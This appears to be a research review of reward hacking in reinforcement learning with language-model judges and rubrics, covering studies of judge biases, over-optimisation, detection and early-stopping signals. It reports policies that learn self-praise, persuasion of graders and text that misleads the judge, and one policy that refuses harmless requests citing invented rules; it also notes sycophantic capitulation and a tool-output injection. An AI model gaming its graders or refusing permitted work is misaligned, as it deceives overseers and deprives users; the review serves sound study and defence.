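GRPO can turn a tiny bias into a large update because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose a judge gives four equally good answers a 7, but adds 0.1 to the one that praises itself. The average is 7.025 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so the self-praising answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Four programs would get the same advantages if one were correct and three failed. Without the division, the advantages would be only 0.075 and −0.025. The bonus matters less when answers differ clearly in quality, but it decides more comparisons as the policy's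 answers become more alike.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes spread to new questions. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

One strict judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 questions about such capitals among the 750 used in training, and the judge rejected 11 of these answers. Llama was then tested on other former-state capitals that were not in the training set. After training, it refused to name 98% of those it had named correctly before. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it answered 94% of these questions correctly, so training had not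 erased the knowledge.

To check that so few verdicts could cause this, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of questions about the capitals of former states when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all of them. The policy could also treat former and present-day states more differently than its judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

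These refusals aren't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the judge's main error was withholding rewards from correct answers. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question but rarely made similar mistakes on new ones. The form of an answer carried over to new questions much more easily, and a grader that favoured long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. Biases towards length or self-praise are therefore especially easy to exploit, since a policy can lengthen almost any answer or add self-praise to it.

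### Over-optimisation, from scalar reward models to rubrics

Researchers first measured this problem, known as over-optimisation, in scalar reward models, including a pair that Anthropic tested in 2022. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimisation by training reward models on the labels of a "gold" model, whose scores stood in for true quality. As a policy trained on one of these reward models, its gold score rose and then fell.

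Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult medical benchmark. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 percentage points from its peak within 600 steps.

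A gap between two judges' scores doesn't prove reward hacking, because one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The remaining alternative to reward hacking is that Claude's errors changed as the policy's answers changed. Yang and colleagues think this is unlikely because the answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

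With a rubric, researchers can also check which criteria the judge wrongly marked as met.

### Errors by the judge

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using one judge for the rewards and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to check its grading. Some runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% in both subjects.

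Their *exploitation rate* measures how much of the policy's latest progress is false. It covers only criteria that the training judge marks as met now but did not mark as met 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of new criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits a function with starting at 1 (weight 3) and stopping before n (weight 2). If the whole panel rejects only the second claim, the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it.

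| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's late progress was therefore false. The rate can rise because the policy exploits more errors or because it has fewer real improvements left to make, and the measure doesn't separate the two. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine. Each set-up had only one training run.

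Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe the cause of each of 53,447 false credits, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. An answer might name a drug but not its dose, for example.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it.
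- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely. It accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but both made every kind of error, in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also stayed stable during training, as the policy found more opportunities for the same kinds of error.

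### Errors in the rubric

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three models to compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Length bias probably does not explain the panel's preference for the original model, because it would have favoured the trained policy's longer answers.

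The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while less than 9% depends on whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids a fault. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

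This also affects the evidence for rubrics in general. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain after step 200. But presence criteria carry about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's own rubrics, so a policy can score higher on HealthBench and still write answers that the panel likes less overall.

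Some rubrics contain mistakes. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", wrongly treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. That answer scored 100 out of 100 overall, while an honest explanation that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

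In the main test, Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and tried to write an unsupported answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. It succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model had written the rubric. On a harder set of 45 tasks, it succeeded at least 36% of the time with ordinary model-written rubrics, but never with rubrics that followed the evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on how another model judges whether an answer is unsupported. For one set of answers, changing only this check raised the success rate from 33% to 76%. The test also used a capable model that could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training must find a rubric's weaknesses by trial and error.

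### How quickly does a policy find a bias?

Real judges have several biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality exactly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

reward = rubric score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × b

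where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. Qwen3-4B trained with each one on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Hacking began when the two parts of the reward had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

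The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings:

| Task | Bias towards | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

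The *odds ratio* shows whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so improving at the task initially pushed the policy away from it. Features with a ratio near 1 had no such disadvantage, and the policy exploited them much sooner. The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency also matters, and that the policy didn't exploit the other two biases because it rarely produced those features on those tasks.

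Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. Training without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge, some policies that had learned to hack showed little or no decline. The bonus was large and easy to isolate, so hacking may develop differently with the smaller, overlapping biases of ordinary judges.

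### Reasoning judges

A judge that reasons at length before giving a score might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Meta, March 2026) tested this with a design like that of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores from 0 to 9. Some predicted the score directly, while others learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning first. The researchers then used these smaller judges to train three policies.

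Training with any of the judges that scored directly, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe reward hacking. Most of the policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither a KL penalty nor giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics from the gold judge prevented it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, but only if the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Reasoning judges that hadn't led to the usual reward hacking. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers barely reflected the difference between direct and reasoning judges. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge had an agreement of 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, yet only the reasoning judge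 led to high gold scores.

The high gold scores were misleading. Most of the improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers read over 100 answers from one Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that the policy consistently refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with invented rules and praised its own answers. It also added text that misled the judge about what it was evaluating. GPT-OSS-120B kept approving these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this pattern.

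The deception also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to the 86.8% scored by OpenAI's o3. This second policy used similar methods, including invented requirements that made the competing answer look incomplete.

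Reasoning made the training judge match the gold judge more closely, including its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit the training judge could therefore exploit the gold judge too. This result also weakens other evidence from Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks, unless a person has read the answers that were scored.

### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Stronger judges reduce exploitation, as the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues showed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school maths, with judges that couldn't see the correct answers. The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and trained for 150 steps. All figures are percentages of its answers to new problems:

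| Judge | Accepted before | Accepted after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 | 100 | 33 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 | 91 | 33 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 58 | 33 | 33 |

The largest judge prevented the decline in accuracy but didn't improve it. This policy was perhaps too small to improve in so few steps, since rewards based on the known answers didn't clearly help it either. Those rewards raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge raised it by more than 4 points. Size alone also didn't reliably predict a judge's strength. Late in training, judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

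Cost is another limit. Yang and colleagues estimate that their gold judge cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

A panel of cheaper judges helps only if their mistakes differ. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states, and the policies trained on those votes refused 85% and 95% of questions about such states' capitals. Rewarding the policy for giving the answer found in most of its samples from before training worked better, with refusals of about 10%. This method suits short factual answers but can't be used to grade essays.

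### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to change the rubric instead of the judge. At each training step, a program removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria and grades every answer in the group on the remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing whenever that criterion has been removed.

On average, removing a fraction f of the criteria only multiplies an answer's lead over its group by 1 − f, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It also adds noise. If the program removes each criterion independently, the variance of the lead is

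f × (1 − f) × sum over criteria of (w × d)²

where w is the criterion's weight and d is the difference between the answer's mark and the group's average. Suppose f is 0.5 and two answers each lead by 4 points. If one answer's lead comes from a single criterion, the variance is 0.25 × 16 = 4. If the other's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, it is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The less reliable signal for the first answer should slow learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

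The table shows the gold judge's average score for Qwen3-8B late in training, with the peak in brackets:

| Training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 28.2 (31.2) | 50.4 (67.5) |
| About 30% of criteria removed | 29.2 (30.9) | 56.8 (69.4) |
| About 50% of criteria removed | 30.1 (31.5) | 57.4 (69.8) |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Removing similar criteria together helped further, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a removed criterion could keep rewarding the same trick. But stopping training at the peak would have helped much more than dropout. Even with the full rubric, the policy's best science score was about 10 points above the average late in training with dropout.

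### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. A stronger judge can, but at a cost. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric C in its prompt, then computes their probabilities with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)] / |y|

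Here y is an answer, |y| is its number of tokens, and x is the original prompt. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. Self-distillation compares probabilities in a similar way, but here the gap is used only to monitor training.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. However, the gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

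Researchers can also detect hacking from training logs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, looks for a suspicious pattern and narrows down when it began. It found the start of hacking in all six CHERRL runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

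Lyu and colleagues tried to predict hacking before training. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's error only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer that triggers the error. They therefore multiplied two rates, which they measured in advance:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 false rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time earns only about 0.7. The first pattern is more dangerous because it appears more often, even though the second is more likely to fool the judge when it appears.

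In all 12 of the main runs where a policy came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in six of these runs, and the policy's habits alone did so in two.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When nearly every honest attempt fails, a wrongly approved response may be the only one rewarded in its group, and GRPO then gives it a large advantage. This advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. An unreliable judge is therefore most dangerous on the problems where the policy most needs extra guidance.

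The experiments used one small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 14 patterns that the researchers had planted through fine-tuning. Without this fine-tuning, the patterns were so rare that no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The method also predicts only the first loophole. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy began to exploit another only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

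## Does keeping feedback in words prevent reward hacking?

In all the examples of reward hacking above, the policy learned from a judge's score. Neither the feedback-conditional policy nor Experiential Learning gives the policy a score. The first method trains it to write answers that fit a comment, and the second trains it to bring its predictions closer to those of a teacher that has read a coach's advice. The developers of both methods argue that this reduces reward hacking, because the policy isn't trained to maximise a score that it could exploit.

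Ye and colleagues, who developed Experiential Learning, call reinforcement learning "reward-seeking" and their own method "distribution-matching". Reinforcement learning trains a model to exploit any feature that correlates with higher reward, whereas Experiential Learning trains it only to match the teacher's predictions.

### The evidence for the claim

Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to supply feedback for both their feedback-conditional policy and GRPO. Later in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores, but the feedback-conditional policy matched GRPO's accuracy in maths. Luo and colleagues conclude that their policy avoided reward hacking.

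This would follow if GRPO's higher scores came without any improvement in quality, but accuracy alone can't show that. The scores covered overall quality, so GRPO may have learned to write clearer solutions. There is also no sign that it gained those scores by giving fewer correct answers. A simpler explanation is that the feedback-conditional policy was optimised less strongly for GPT-5-nano's scores. Stopping GRPO early would also lower its scores, without making the method more resistant to hacking.

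Ye and colleagues also tested their policies on 1,000 of the training prompts. GRPO gained more than Experiential Learning on these prompts, but Experiential Learning gained more on new prompts from the same source and on two other chat benchmarks. The pattern was similar whether the feedback came from the original policy or from GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues interpret GRPO's larger gain on the training prompts as a form of reward hacking.

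It looks more like overfitting than reward hacking, since a trick such as self-praise should fool a judge on new prompts too. GRPO's score on new prompts also rose. The experiment is good evidence that coaching generalises better, but it would show that coaching resists hacking only if people or an independent judge found that GRPO's answers had got worse.

### The reward hidden in the words

Luo and colleagues' own derivation weakens the claim that there is nothing to exploit. In their method, the log-probability of praise acts as a hidden reward, which is higher for any answer that wins praise by flattering the reviewer.

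Suppose 5% of a policy's answers contain self-praise but are otherwise as good as the rest. The reviewer praises 90% of the answers with self-praise and 60% of the others. Each round of training multiplies the odds of self-praise by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the policy learns perfectly, the share of answers with self-praise rises from 5% to about 29% after five rounds and 75% after ten.

Luo and colleagues require feedback to be "non-deceptive", meaning that it follows the reviewer's usual distribution of comments. A sincere reviewer with a consistent bias meets this requirement.

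Self-distillation has a similar hidden reward. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, add up the advantages of all the tokens in an answer y, given a prompt x and feedback f:

sum over t of log [π(yₜ | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)] = log [p(f | x, y) / p(f | x)]

The equation assumes that the model's predictions with and without the feedback are consistent with Bayes' rule. The right-hand side is large when the answer makes the feedback much more likely than it would otherwise be. An answer can do this by solving the problem well, but also by having features that fit the feedback regardless of the question. If the feedback is "be well organised", for example, adding headings might be enough. Shen and colleagues' method, CREDIT, uses other prompts in the batch to separate the part specific to the question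 from the generic part.

Matching a teacher's predictions can also go badly wrong. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that minimising the KL divergence used in these methods is equivalent to maximising the teacher's log-probabilities plus a bonus for varied output. They then trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the larger Qwen3-4B as its teacher. The results on three years of AIME problems were:

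| Model | Correct (%) | Reached the length limit (%) | Severely repetitive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Policy before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Policy after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The teacher almost never wrote overlong, repetitive answers, but it favoured them when it rescored the policy's answers. One likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the policy matched the teacher's preferences more and more closely while its answers got worse. Training without the answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by about three percentage points.

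In principle, a fixed teacher limits how much a bias can grow, because training stops changing the policy once it matches the teacher. In this experiment, the policy became far more repetitive than its teacher. However, the teacher read no written feedback and was a different model from the policy. Experiential Learning normally uses a copy of the original policy as the teacher, which may be safer. With a better-matched teacher, Cui and colleagues raised another policy's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition.

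*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a policy towards a teacher with a higher average reward can still lower the policy's reward, depending on where their predictions differ.

### What if the feedback is wrong?

Experiments in which models read feedback without further training suggest that many teachers would follow bad feedback rather than ignore it, and so would not protect the policy from it.

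In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At the first stage's rates of 31.0% and 6.3%, telling the model it is wrong corrects more answers than it spoils only if the claim is true more than about 83% of the time (31.0 / (31.0 + 6.3) ≈ 0.83).

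Two other small models did even worse in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). When pressed to reconsider, they gave up correct answers 42% and 43% of the time but fixed wrong ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

Stronger models vary more in how they respond when a user challenges their answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 short exchanges. When a question had a true answer, one model worked through it again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The models that gave in when a user asserted the opposite answer weren't necessarily the ones that gave in to a vague challenge.

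Telling a model that its answer is wrong may do more harm than the criticism that follows. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a small test with 20 correct answers per model. GPT-5.2 abandoned 20% of them when asked whether it was sure, but none when its reasoning was criticized, unless the prompt also included a statement that the answer was incorrect. Developers could therefore leave such statements out of the teacher's prompt.

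RLTF-SD, Critique-GRPO and GOLF add another safeguard by using a reward to check the revised answer. If bad criticism turns a correct program into a faulty one, a unit test can catch the mistake. For chat and writing, a language model usually does the checking, and it may share the critic's bias. Huang and colleagues, who developed GOLF, warn that training could reinforce biases in judges' critiques, but they didn't test this.

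### Feedback loops and persuasion

Written feedback can also start a harmful loop. When Luo and colleagues included praise for conciseness in the feedback, their policy's answers kept getting shorter. Earlier, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that such loops can occur without any change to a model's weights.

In one experiment, GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. Before each revision, another instance of GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, commented on the essay and scored it. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while scores from human readers fell in the last round. When the same model judged each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

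The judge's scores diverged from the human scores mainly when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. If one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The problem was milder with GPT-4. The experiment shows that adding comments to a score doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it didn't test comments alone, because the author also saw the judge's scores.

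A policy might also learn to influence what the critic writes. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language in an answer led language models acting as judges to score it higher, and that combining techniques strengthened the effect. Warnings in the judge's prompt only partly reduced the effect. The study measured scores, but a judge that gives a poor answer a high score will probably also write a favourable comment.

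Text feedback can contain instructions as well as opinions, which a unit test score can't, although the score can still be wrong. Tayal and colleagues cite an attack through tool output that succeeded against GPT-4o 96.7% of the time. Such attacks target agents in use, but tool messages can also enter a teacher's prompt during training. Tayal and colleagues recommend recording the source of each piece of feedback so that a model can weight it by how trustworthy the source is.

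### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have added a known bias to written feedback and compared the damage with that from a biased score. CHERRL, in which Wang and colleagues added biases to a judge's score, provides only the scalar half. A full comparison could work as follows:

1. Researchers instruct one language model to favour a useless feature, such as self-praise. It serves as both judge and coach.
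2. They train one copy of a policy with GRPO on its scores and another with Experiential Learning on its advice. Two more copies train with an unbiased version of the same model.
3. They compare the policies at equal distances from the original model, measured by KL divergence, so that slow learning doesn't look like resistance to hacking.
4. People who don't know which policy wrote each answer judge its quality, and a program counts how often the useless feature appears.

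Either method could be less prone to reward hacking. GRPO can exploit a bias only if the policy sometimes produces the favoured feature by chance. A coach can recommend the feature by name, and the teacher may then make it more likely in every answer. However, GRPO keeps rewarding the feature as long as some answers in a group have it and others don't, while a teacher may recommend it only in moderation.

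### Can people check the feedback?

Even if written feedback doesn't prevent reward hacking, it makes hacking easier to notice. If the model giving feedback keeps recommending self-praise, a developer can discover this by reading its advice or searching for the phrase, but couldn't tell from a score of 8 alone.

Reading a judge's reasons can also reveal problems that its accuracy score doesn't show. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. But on NVIDIA's preference data, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When each model supplied the rewards for training a policy, both policies' rewards rose steadily, but on other benchmarks the policy trained with Qwen3-14B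 improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

This comparison involves only two reward models, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the models' reasons matched them. A judge can also give a good reason that had nothing to do with its verdict. To test for this, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false dates to pairs of answers, labelling one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. They then swapped the labels. The table shows how much the judges' choices shifted towards the answer labelled as newer, and how often their explanations mentioned the date:

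| Judge | Factual questions: shift (%) | Factual questions: date mentioned (%) | Creative writing: shift (%) | Creative writing: date mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift in creative writing, 71%, and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it on factual questions but were no less biased. The judges had to keep their explanations short, which may account for some omissions. All six models are also now old. Even so, GPT-4o's explanations contained no trace of a bias that affected many of its verdicts.

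Changing how judges work can help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that misleading labels affected judges' explanations as well as their verdicts. The effect was much smaller when a judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and then had to base its scores on those notes without editing them. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained judges to prefer sound justifications among those that reached the correct verdict. This improved accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points on a measure that counts a verdict only if it stays the same when the answers swap places.

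Using another language model to check explanations is less reliable if it is only asked whether they are correct. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a system had denied a request. An explanation was useful if changing the facts it named would have led to approval. Three judge models rated the reasons in 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, but these ratings identified the useful explanations only slightly better than chance. When asked directly whether the changes would reverse the decision, one judge separated useful from useless explanations almost perfectly.

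Developers can apply the same idea to critiques by testing them. If a judge's critique gives the `+ 1` as the reason for the Python function's low score, removing the `+ 1` should raise the score. If the score stays low, or rises just as much after a formatting change, the critique probably didn't give the real reason.

A hidden bias may matter less when the policy learns from advice than when it learns from scores. A judge biased toward newer answers gives them higher scores, and GRPO trains the policy on those scores, so the policy learns the bias. If a coach has the same bias but never mentions dates, its advice can convey the bias only indirectly, for example through which faults it criticises. The feedback-conditional policy lacks this protection because it can learn the bias from which answers a reviewer praises, even if the reviewer never explains the preference.
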